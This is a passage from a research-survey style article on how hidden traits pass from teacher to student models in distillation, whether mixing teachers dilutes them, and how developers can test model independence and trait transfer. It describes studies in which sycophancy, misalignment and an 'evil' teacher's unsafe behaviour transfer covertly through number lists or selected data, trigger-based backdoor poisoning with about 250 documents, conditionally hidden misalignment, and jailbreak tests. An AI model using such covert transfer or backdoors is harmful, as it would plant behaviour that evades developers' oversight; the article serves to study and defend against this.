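A developer therefore has to test a pair of models in the roles they will actually have. A teacher may barely affect a student with its own base model because that base model is bad at learning the trait, and a different student could pick up more. Measuring how strongly the teacher shows the trait isn't enough either. Tang and colleagues trained one set of teachers on documents that mentioned bears near the beginning and another on documents that mentioned them near the end. Both sets had about equally strong preferences for bears, but the first set passed on far less of that preference.

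### Traits that travel through meaning

Ordinary writing, unlike lists of numbers, can keep faint hints of a trait even after filtering. In the example about medicines, none of A's answers flatters anyone, but A's habit of pleasing users might make them slightly more reassuring on average. Any model trained on human text would interpret that tone in much the same way, so C could pick it up whatever its base model.

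*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that a trait can cross between models even when the teacher writes none of the training data. As Feng and colleagues describe the method, it starts with existing pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The teacher then selects the pairs in which an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, would most increase its own preference for the marked answer. Each pair can look ordinary, but together they reward the instructed behavior. If the same instruction shifts another model's probabilities in a similar way, training on these pairs should push that model in the same direction.

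*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* used this method to select data for sycophancy and for misalignment, which are much closer to what developers worry about than a preference for owls. Every student model tested showed more of the chosen trait than it did before training or after training on randomly selected pairs.

The result also matters for graders such as model B in the medicines example. If B tends to choose flattering answers, C can learn to flatter even if its base model differs from both A's and B's. An ordinary grader's biases probably have a weaker effect, because it selects for quality, while these experiments deliberately selected for the trait.

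Tang and colleagues also cite *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which found that favourable sentiment towards a subject such as the United Kingdom can transfer between models from different families.

Some researchers object to calling this subliminal learning. They would reserve that name for signals that depend on a particular model's weights, and call the rest subtle generalization, because the student is learning from faint but real associations in the text. The evidence supports this distinction. Feng and colleagues report that, in follow-up studies, people and language models could often identify the favoured subject by reading the data from *Phantom Transfer*. Those studies attributed the transfer between model families to traces of the subject left in the data, and Feng and colleagues' own results fit that explanation.

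The two kinds of transfer call for different safeguards. If the meaning of the training data conveys the trait, changing the student's base model does little to stop it, but another model may be able to find the trait in the data. If the signal depends on the teacher's own weights, changing the student's base model usually blocks most of the transfer, though a model from another lineage may not detect anything unusual in the data.

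*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* gives some evidence that the first kind can be found. Its method, SALVE, searches for the instruction that best explains a set of training data. SALVE detected the trait in the data selected for sycophancy or misalignment, and almost always returned generic instructions that pointed to neither when the data was selected at random. Such a search is more useful than reading examples one at a time, because the trait may show up only in the data as a whole.

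## Does mixing several teachers in one dataset dilute their traits?

Mixing teachers from different lineages can greatly weaken a hidden trait, especially if its signal depends on one particular model. But the effect varies with how the developer divides the work among the teachers, and mixing does little to weaken a trait that they all have and express in similar ways.

Suppose model A, which may flatter users, shares a base model with the student, C. If A is one of four teachers that each write an equal share of the answers, 25% of C's training data still comes from A. Replacing A with a teacher from another lineage would remove A's answers entirely, but mixing keeps whatever A is good at and doesn't require the developer to know which teacher has the trait. However, using more teachers also raises the chance that at least one has an unwanted trait, so mixing helps only if a small share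 of affected data does little harm.

### Two teachers with the same preference

Schrodi and colleagues gave a Qwen teacher and a Gemma teacher the same hidden preference and trained a student on a mixture of their data. In most cases, the mixing suppressed the transfer of the preference to the student.

Every example came from a teacher with the preference, so if the data had conveyed it through something any model could pick up, two teachers should have taught it about as well as one. The result therefore fits the idea that each teacher's signal depends on how that model represents the preference. For example, if training on Qwen's numbers alone strengthened a Qwen student's preference by 10 points and training on Gemma's had no effect, a half-and-half mixture might strengthen it by about 5.

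The reduction can be larger than this calculation predicts. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues also found that transfer nearly disappeared when an unbiased teacher wrote 25% of the data. Proportional dilution would have left three quarters of the effect. One possible reason is that a student's preferences must shift by a certain amount before it names a new favourite, so a smaller shift may leave its answer unchanged. The unbiased teacher's data may also contradict the few tokens that carry most of the signal.

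The explanation has limits, because Tang and colleagues found weak transfer even between models with different bases. A second teacher with the same trait may therefore add a little to the effect. Results from lists of numbers may also not hold for more realistic data. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed transfer too. But when Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues tried this with step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, many students still picked up the teacher's favourite animal (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026).

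In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) replaced up to 20% of a strong teacher's data with data from a weaker model they trusted. The student picked up less of the hidden preference, but it also gained less mathematical skill.

### Does the share or the amount of data matter?

In a dataset of fixed size, adding teachers reduces both the share and the number of examples each one writes. But developers may add teachers to get more data. If A has written 40,000 examples and three new teachers write 40,000 each, A's share falls from 100% to 25%, but C still trains on all 40,000 of A's examples.

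How strongly a hidden preference transfers through ordinary text seems to depend on the percentage of affected examples in the dataset and not on their number, as Draganov and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer*.

Adding clean data does not always dilute deliberate poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, a hundredfold increase in clean data also made little difference.

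These findings are compatible if clean data weakens a trait mainly by contradicting it. An unbiased teacher's answers show the student how to handle similar requests without the preference. But clean examples that never contain the trigger don't show the student how to respond to it, so adding more of them changes little. Diluting a dataset is therefore a better defence against a teacher's general tendencies than against behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances.

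More data from one teacher can also make its trait clearer. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 teachers, each with a different favourite animal, write lists of numbers. They trained a student on each teacher's lists and compared it with a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's lists. The teacher's favourite gained more over the control than any other animal in only 2 of the 16 cases with 1,000 lists, but in 14 with 40,000. Small datasets often pushed students towards a related animal, such as a lion when the teacher preferred tigers.

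A more harmful trait also grew stronger with more data. Dong and colleagues told a teacher to be evil and again had it write only numbers. Human raters judged 11.7% of the student's answers unsafe when it was trained on 10,000 lists and 38.0% when it was trained on 40,000, compared with 3.3% for a control student. In the animal and plant experiments, distinct lists had a larger effect than repeated ones, as Feng and colleagues also found.

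Dong and colleagues did not vary the share of data from a biased teacher, so their results don't show how much other teachers' data would have offset this growth. But the results do show that a developer who tests a mixture on a few thousand examples may see a faint trait, or the wrong one, and miss what the full dataset would teach.

Different traits also don't necessarily cancel out. Dong and colleagues prompted a teacher to like both an animal and a plant. In small datasets, the preference that came first in the prompt was stronger, but the other emerged as the dataset grew. When they mixed data from both prompt orders, students picked up the two preferences more evenly. So a mixture of teachers with different flaws could produce a student with several of them.

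### Dilution can make a trait conditional

Adding clean data can hide a trait instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were harmful, and the harmful ones were all for fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, but when the researchers changed three of these questions to mention fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, 1.4% to 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The harmful content was visible, so a grader could have caught it.

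Clarke and colleagues found that a hidden trait can also become conditional, and that adding clean data can even make it appear. They told a teacher to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts containing a particular name. A student with the same base model trained on these lists and never answered in German. They then added far more lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. A new student trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the original name, but never when it didn't.

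Clarke and colleagues attribute this to which feature of the examples the student associates with the trait. In the first set of lists, the German influence always appears with both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a name. The student associates it mainly with the task, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The added lists contain the same task without the German influence, so the student learns to associate the influence with the name, which can come up in any conversation. A simple regression model with one variable for the task and one for the name reproduces the main pattern. As this explanation predicts, the effect disappeared when they removed the names from all the examples.

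This doesn't contradict the finding that mixing in 25% unbiased data nearly stopped the transfer of a preference. In that experiment, the biased data alone passed on the preference, and the student probably had no obvious cue for telling the two teachers' examples apart. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the student had such a cue, and the biased data had no visible effect until they added the clean lists.

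Mixed datasets often contain such cues because developers tend to assign teachers by subject. If A writes all the medical answers while other teachers cover programming and law, the subject shows which answers came from A. Clarke and colleagues warn that a student might then express A's trait only in A's subject, so tests on other subjects would miss it. This risk is relevant to recipes like NVIDIA's and Solar Open 2's, which combine many specialist teachers into one model. It is still only plausible, because Clarke and colleagues did not test a mixture of specialists. Their language-model experiments used two small models and data they had constructed to show the effect.

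A developer can reduce the risk by having every teacher write about every subject, although differences in style may still reveal who wrote what. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing or standardising features that identify the source, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data. Whatever the mixture, it makes sense to test the student separately in each subject a teacher covered, and to check both the combined dataset and each teacher's part.

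### Traits that all the teachers share

*Bridging SFT and RL* (2026), which proposes training on several teachers before reinforcement learning, gives a formula for what mixing can and cannot remove. It divides each teacher's bias into a part that all language models share and a part specific to that teacher. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, a mixture of m teachers has an expected squared bias of

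E[‖bias‖²] = ‖b_shared‖² + σ² / m,

where σ² measures the average size of the specific biases. As with averaging graders' scores, a larger m shrinks only the second term. The formula also assumes that the student learns an average of its teachers, so it doesn't cover a trait that the student shows only in one teacher's subject.

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) measured how mixing affects behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama models on answers to the same questions, written by one Llama model, by four models from different developers, or by people. The fine-tuned models then judged pairs of news summaries. The table shows how strongly the 70-billion-parameter Llama preferred its own summaries to the others, and AI summaries to human ones. Zero means no preference, and 1 is the maximum.

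| Who wrote the training answers | Preference for its own summaries | Preference for AI over human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.238 | 0.620 |
| One medium-sized model | 0.179 | 0.613 |
| Four medium-sized models | 0.126 | 0.608 |
| One large model | 0.149 | 0.613 |
| Four large models | 0.122 | 0.613 |
| People | 0.060 | 0.498 |

Using four teachers instead of one reduced the model's preference for its own summaries, a trait specific to one model. It hardly changed the preference for AI text, a trait the teachers probably share. This fits the formula. The results with small teachers fit less well, because using four instead of one lowered the preference for AI text from 0.598 to 0.488.

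The experiment also can't show that variety itself caused the improvement. The single teacher was always a Llama model, so the mixture may have reduced Llama's self-preference just by containing less Llama text. Llama also had both biases before fine-tuning, so the results show how well different data remove an existing bias and are only indirect evidence about whether a student would acquire a new one.

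The effects on safety were less predictable. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the fine-tuned models harmful requests combined with jailbreaks and looked for answers that were both harmful and well written. Training on data from one small teacher or from several large ones was especially risky. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that each large model may have consistent safeguards, but that a mixture gives the student conflicting signals about when to refuse. A Llama model scored the answers, and it may be biased when judging other Llama models. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a mixture of well-behaved teachers will produce an equally well-behaved student.

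### Why developers mix teachers

Developers who mix teachers often do so to improve benchmark scores, and the results vary. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) trained small models on solutions from either one teacher or twelve, keeping the total number of solutions the same, and then used reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the model with twelve teachers solved 65.1% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt, while the model with one teacher solved 34.1%.

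Much of the benefit may come from the variety of the solutions rather than the number of teachers. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had one model write all the solutions, then selected ones that took either varied or similar approaches. Across ten mathematics tests, choosing varied approaches raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points. The researchers measured only problem solving, so their results don't show whether the students picked up fewer of their teachers' traits.

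Published results differ on whether mixing teachers improves scores. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), which describes a model for telecommunications, attributes its scores of 75.0 on each of two tests to a mixture of teachers. A version with one teacher scored 65.2 and 72.9, but it also used a more generic method to write its data, so the mixture may not explain the whole difference. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that mixing several teachers' reasoning led to lower scores than using the best single teacher, perhaps because their styles of reasoning conflicted.

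*OpenMMReasoner* (2025) describes a recipe for training models to reason about images and text. Its developers compared several teachers, kept only the best, Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, and then collected several checked solutions to each question. This is an easy way to get variety, but the student depends entirely on one lineage. If the teacher has a hidden trait and shares a base model with the student, the extra solutions may also strengthen the trait, since Dong and colleagues found that transfer grew with the number of distinct examples.

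## How can a developer tell whether two models are independent?

A developer usually can't prove that two models are independent, but can often find out that they aren't. Model names and documentation are a weak guide. Testing for the harm itself is more useful, such as checking whether a grader misses the writer's errors or a student picks up a trait from its teacher.

### Why a vendor's name is weak evidence

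A grader from a company with no business ties to the developer may still be closely related to the model it checks. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, treats a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all three conditions while fine-tuning the same base model.

Companies that pretrain their own models still collect much of the same public text. Some of that text now comes from chatbots, so a company can train on a rival's outputs without querying the rival's model. Two unrelated models can also fail together because the developer gave them the same system prompt or search tool.

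### Disputed distillation between companies

Companies can also train their models directly on the outputs of another company's models. NVIDIA names the outside models it used in training Nemotron 3 Ultra, but in other cases, whether a model was trained this way is disputed.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from its model Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It used IP addresses and other technical data to attribute the exchanges, with some confirmation from other companies. It also alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed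 reported the accusation.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

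In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

In September, several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

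Even if the allegations are true, the number of exchanges does not show how much the other models learned from Claude. Anthropic can see the requests sent to Claude but not how other companies train their models, and it competes with the companies it accuses. EconoTimes, in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. But distillation can require very little data, so even the smallest alleged campaign could have mattered. A developer who wants Qwen to grade Claude's answers has good reason to test the pair first.

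Distillation, such as training another model on Claude's text, could pass on Claude's factual errors and its preferences about what makes a good answer, which matters if one model grades the other. Unlike sharing a base model, it would not give the two models the same initial weights, so hidden traits that depend on those weights should be less likely to pass between them.

### The mislabelled seed models

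Documentation can be wrong even when developers publish their models and training recipe in full. The PolyPythias collection includes three models that were supposed to see the same text in the same order as Pythia-160M but start from different random weights. Tang and colleagues needed such models to test whether a shared initialization matters for hidden trait transfer, so they checked the published checkpoints.

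At step 0, the random weights differed from Pythia-160M's. Treating each set of weights as a vector, the distance between them was about √2 times the length of either one. This is expected by chance, because two random vectors with very many coordinates are almost perpendicular, and Pythagoras's theorem then gives √2. But at step 1, the weights were identical to Pythia-160M's, so something had apparently replaced the new weights with the original ones.

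To confirm that the finished models descended from the replaced weights, Tang and colleagues looked at the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token, plus padding rows that correspond to no token. The training text never affects the padding rows, so they change only through weight decay, a routine step that shrinks them without changing their direction. In the finished models, these rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997.

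They also used the table to check the order of the data. Early in training, the rows for some rare tokens have not yet changed, and models that read the same text in the same order leave the same rows unchanged. This check exposed a second error in the collection: some models that were supposed to share a data order did not.

Tang and colleagues therefore retrained Pythia-160M from two new sets of initial weights, and retrained the original twice for comparison. Even then, the two versions of the training software they used lowered the learning rate on different schedules, which they noticed because the padding rows had shrunk by different amounts.

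A close match between the weights of two finished models is strong evidence that they share a base model, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. A mismatch is weaker evidence that they have different origins. In this case, the mislabelled models ended training about as far from Pythia-160M as models trained on the text in a different order. Padding rows could still reveal a shared start, but not every model has them. Comparing weights also requires open weights, and it doesn't show what text or other models were used to train the two models.

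### Testing whether a grader misses the writer's errors

For a writer and a grader, the developer can measure the overlap directly. Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio, which compares how often the grader misses the writer's own errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source:

ρ = miss rate on the writer's errors / miss rate on other errors.

A ratio of 1 means that the grader misses this writer's errors at the same rate as other errors. Suppose model B, the grader, misses 20 of the 50 errors that model A made in a test, but only 20 of 200 errors that people planted. The miss rates are 40% and 10%, so the ratio is 4. The 95% confidence interval is wide because there are so few errors, but at about 2.3 to 6.8 it still clearly excludes 1.

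A high ratio can also occur when A and B are unrelated, if A's errors are harder to spot than the planted ones. The developer can check this by giving both sets of errors to a grader from another lineage. If that grader misses 12% of A's errors and 10% of the planted ones, B probably shares a blind spot with A. If it also misses 40% of A's errors, they are probably hard for many models, and replacing B with that grader would not help. The miss rate on A's own errors matters more than the ratio when choosing a grader.

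The developer needs to know which answers are wrong, and the result applies only to the kinds of error in the test. CAPA and the error correlations described earlier have the same limits. A grader that catches A's outdated doses may still miss its invented references, so it makes sense to calculate the ratio separately for each kind of error.

### Predicting shared errors from ordinary answers

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) introduces a method that uses file compression to look for common patterns in how two models write. If two texts share many patterns, a compression program can store them together in much less space than it can separately. The method requires neither the models' weights nor an answer key.

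They tested 38 models, which form 703 pairs, in five steps:

1. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests.
2. For each pair of models, they matched up the answers to the same request and calculated how different the two texts in each match were.
3. They shuffled the bytes (roughly, the characters) within each answer and repeated the calculation. Shuffling keeps the length and the mix of characters but destroys the order.
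4. For each request, they used a regression across all the pairs to predict the original distance from the shuffled one. The difference between the actual and predicted distance shows how much two models differ in the way they arrange text.
5. They averaged this difference over all the requests.

The distance in step 2 is the normalised compression distance. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

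NCD = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

For example, if two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 750 bytes together, the distance is (750 − 400) / 500, or 0.7. If they shared no patterns, they would compress to about 900 bytes together, and the distance would be 1.

Tieman and Markou then tested whether this measure predicts shared errors on ten families of benchmarks in mathematics, science and other subjects. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They adjusted this rate for the two models' error rates and for how often other models gave the same wrong answer to each question.

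The table shows the average rank correlation between several measures of difference and shared wrong answers, after adjusting for the models' accuracy. A negative number means pairs that differ more tend to share fewer wrong answers.

| Measure of difference | Correlation with shared wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Compression distance, original text | +0.10 |
| Compression distance, shuffled text | +0.15 |
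| Compression distance after removing the part predicted by shuffled text | −0.15 |
| Difference in meaning | −0.02 |

The shuffling step is essential because without it the measure correlates in the wrong direction. Differences in meaning had almost no predictive value on their own. When Tieman and Markou also adjusted for meaning, the correlation for their measure strengthened to −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmark families, but clearly different from zero on only four.

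The effect is real but small. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after adjusting for accuracy and meaning. The adjusted rate of shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The measure can help a developer decide which pairs to test first, but it can't show that a particular pair is independent.

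A developer also can't apply this measure to two models alone, because the regression needs a larger group for comparison. The study was observational, so it does not show that choosing models with a high score produces a better panel. It covered only pairs, so its results can't determine how often all members of a larger panel fail together.

### Testing whether a hidden trait passes to the student

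None of these checks measures whether a student would pick up its teacher's hidden traits. A developer can test this by giving the teacher a harmless preference, such as a favourite tree, and checking whether the student acquires it. The experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest how to design such a pilot:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the teacher to have the preference. Choose something that both base models already mention occasionally, so that a small increase is possible to detect.
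2. Have this teacher produce training data or probabilities as it would in the real pipeline, with the same prompts and filters. Train several students on them with the planned method and amount of data.
3. Train control students in the same way from a control teacher that has the same base model but no added preference. In their soft-label experiments, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the control teachers on similar documents that mentioned a neutral detail, such as a lighthouse, instead of a popular animal.
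4. Train another group of students that share the teacher's base model, to find out whether the test can detect transfer at all.
5. Ask all the students questions that were not used in training, and compare their answers with those of the controls.
6. Swap the roles of the two base models and repeat the test.

Transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other, so a developer should skip the last step only if the two models will never swap roles.

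A positive result may come from open mentions of the preference that got past the filter. Tang and colleagues checked for this in their soft-label experiments by having a larger model search the filtered text for references to the target animal. It flagged 0.29% of the texts written by students of biased teachers and 0.09% of those written by control students, so a few references may have remained. If students from several unrelated base models all pick up the preference about equally, the meaning of the data probably carries it.

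A null result is informative only if the test had a good chance of detecting a real effect. Among the Pythia pairs that differed in both initialization and data order, 19% of the students beat every control. If each run in a pilot had a 19% chance of detecting the effect, five independent runs would have about a 35% chance of all missing it (0.81⁵). It would take 15 runs to bring this chance below 5%.

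If only the students that share the teacher's base model acquire the preference, strong transfer of that preference is unlikely for this pair under the tested conditions. If neither group acquires it, the pilot provides very little evidence, because a teacher that barely affects students built on its own base model can still affect students built on a different one.

Even a convincing null result does not rule out the transfer of other traits, such as flattery that passes through the tone of the answers. How a teacher acquires a trait also affects how much of it is passed on. Tang and colleagues found that first-person documents gave teachers a stronger preference than third-person documents did, but that those teachers passed on less of it. A preference planted for a pilot may therefore spread more or less easily than a flaw the teacher picked up in ordinary training. The developer should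 also repeat the test after changing either base model or switching from text to probabilities.

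## What does mixing base models cost, and what are the alternatives?

Mixing base models can make a pipeline worse as well as more expensive. The added models are often weaker than the best one, and a student model may learn less from a teacher whose writing style is unfamiliar. The expense matters most for developers that have to pretrain a second base model. Leading developers are the most likely to be in this position, because their rivals may forbid them to train on the outputs of comparable models. Several cheaper methods reduce hidden traits or shared errors without a second base model, but none of them handles both well.

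### Weaker models can cancel the benefit

The clearest evidence on quality comes from combining models' answers to users' questions, not from training. In a mixture of agents, several models answer a question and another model uses their answers to write a final one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that a mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

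Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the variety of models was responsible. In a two-layer system, they replaced the six different models with six answers from the strongest one, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and the score rose from 59.1% to 65.7%. Individually, the six models scored between 25.4% and 53.1%, averaging 37%, so most of the answers in the mixture were much worse than WizardLM's. Wang and colleagues' headline score of 65.1% is almost as high as the single-model result, so the size of the gap may depend on how the mixture is built.

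Li and colleagues also tested three smaller models, each best at one subject: general knowledge, programming or mathematics. On each subject's test, combining six answers from the best model for that subject worked better than any of 13 mixtures. Even on a combined test designed to suit mixtures, only two of the 13 scored higher, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

Mixing can still perform better when the models are about equally good. In Chen's comparison of such models, described earlier, the mixed groups performed better in all 60 random splits of the data. But on MATH-500, where the models' errors overlapped more, the advantage fell from 2.7 to 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant.

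In principle, a developer could avoid the loss by sending each question to the model that handles it best. Chen calculated that perfect routing among 15 models would raise accuracy by 4.4 points on a mix of easier tests, but none of four real routers reliably achieved any of that gain. One of them, GPT-5-mini, read a summary of every model's strengths and picked the best overall model every time.

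Mixing training data involves a similar trade-off. Prasanna and colleagues mixed in data from a weaker model, which reduced both the hidden preference and the gain in skill.

### Do students learn less from unfamiliar teachers?

Even a strong teacher from another model family can make a student model worse. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the programming of Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is good at code, as the teacher. The table shows the student's scores on two programming tests after training on different versions of the data.

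| Who wrote the training data | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.35 | 18.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.10 | 8.73 |
| Each model wrote half of the examples | 21.95 | 11.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, after seeing gpt-oss-120b's answer | 19.26 | 14.22 |
| Both models took turns within each example | 36.69 | 25.43 |

Huang and colleagues blame the drop on differences in style, such as the phrases that connect one step of reasoning to the next. In the version that worked, gpt-oss-120b wrote the parts that solve the problem, while Qwen3-8B wrote the connecting phrases and the final answer. A small classifier controlled when to switch between them. But style can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell when Qwen3-8B wrote everything with gpt-oss-120b's answer as a guide.

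The loss also depends on the student model. A larger Qwen3 model and the base version of Qwen3-8B both improved somewhat when trained only on gpt-oss-120b's text, although the base version remained well behind the finished reasoning model. The risk seems greatest when a developer retrains a model that already has a settled way of reasoning.

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, found a similar pattern without any task. They had several models write text without a prompt, then trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 5 million tokens from each. Its own text helped most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with different training, helped less. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm. A Llama student gained no more from Qwen's text than from its own, so Qwen's text wasn't better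 for every student. The students were tiny and the text was almost random, so the order of the teachers is more informative than the size of the effect.

A more realistic experiment suggests that a teacher's quality matters more than its family. *Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compared 12 teachers on four student base models in Arabic, German and Indonesian. A teacher from the student's family ranked in the top two for three of the four base models. The exception was Llama 3.1, whose models were weak multilingual teachers overall. But Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked in the top three for all four base models, and the best teacher for the Gemma student was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The ranking may overstate the advantage of family, since each teacher's score depended partly on how predictable its text was to the student's base model.

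A developer can also select teachers' answers by how easily the student can learn from them. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) describes ranking answers from nine teachers this way. The ranking favoured teachers from the student's own family more than random choice would, but many of the selected answers still came from other families.

These results imply a conflict between learning and safety, because the related models that are easiest to learn from are also the most likely to pass on hidden traits. The conflict is weaker for graders. A student doesn't imitate a grader's writing, so a grader's unfamiliar style does no harm.

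### Tokenizers, servers and tests

Soft-label distillation is difficult when two models divide text differently. Suppose the teacher treats "painkiller" as one token and gives it a probability of 20%, while the student splits it into "pain" and "killer". If the student gives "pain" a probability of 50%, and "killer" 40% after "pain", its probability for the whole word is also 20%. But a token-by-token comparison still shows a large difference, partly because the student's 50% also covers words such as "painful".

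Ignoring the tokens that don't match, as Tang and colleagues did, works only if most tokens match. Otherwise the developer has to train the student on the teacher's text alone, which teaches the student less but also makes hidden traits less likely to pass to it.

Each added model also needs servers, maintenance and testing. Huang and colleagues report that their system of two alternating models still generates data more slowly than it should in theory. Testing for shared errors can be cheap. Chen's experiments covered up to 67 models and cost about $270 in usage fees. Testing for hidden traits costs more because it requires training. If, as calculated earlier, a pilot needs 15 student runs per teacher to have a good chance of detecting a weak effect, five teachers require 75 runs, plus the controls. If a supplier updates its model, the developer may have to repeat these runs.

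### The price of a second pretraining run

A developer who can't use an outside model could pretrain a second base model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates what three companies spent on the final training of the models they released. The dollar amounts for MiniMax and Z.ai in the last column follow from their percentages.

| Company | Period | All research and development compute | Final training runs |
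|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | About $500 million (9.6%) |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million (22.6%) |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million (12.3%) |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released and other research. The final runs cover about a year's worth of models and include fine-tuning, so one more base model of the usual size would cost only part of the amount in the last column.

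But this low price applies only if the developer reuses its existing recipe. A second run with new initial weights and the same text can weaken the transfer of hidden traits, but the new model will probably make many of the same mistakes as the first. Reducing these shared errors as well would cost more, because the developer would need different text and training methods, and may have to pay for experiments to make them work.

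Costs have risen since those estimates. The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. Epoch AI also cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. If final runs took a tenth of that, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they together cost about $400 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A second run also occupies chips that the developer could have used for its next model.

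### Which outside models may a developer use?

Buying access to another company's model avoids the cost of pretraining, but the contract may rule out using that model for training. OpenAI's *Business terms* bar customers from using outputs "to develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". OpenAI's 2025 services agreement has the same ban, with a "Permitted Exception", and the company's *Europe Terms of Use* also forbid using outputs to develop competing models. The wording seems to cover graders as well as teachers, since a developer who trains on a grader's scores is also using outputs.

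Another frontier developer is clearly competing with OpenAI, though a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own staff may not be. Unless the developer can negotiate permission, it has to pretrain a second base model or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, subject to their licences.

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap may differ in other fields, and it is larger for a developer training a model stronger than any yet released. An open-weight model may have little to teach that model, but it could still help as a grader if it catches errors that the developer's own graders miss.

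NVIDIA's documented practice is consistent with this, since the five outside models mentioned earlier as sources of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data all come from families with downloadable weights. Developers who use outside teachers usually seem to want better performance or lower costs, and any protection a second lineage provides is a side effect. Huang and colleagues, for example, chose gpt-oss-120b for its skill at code. Denain and Wu note that companies behind the frontier can save on experiments by training on data from leading models.

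An open-weight model may also have learned from a closed one. Denain and Wu mention that the company Andon Labs found that GLM-5 often calls itself Claude. They consider this very weak evidence of distillation, because GLM-5 could have learned to do this from AI-written text on the web.

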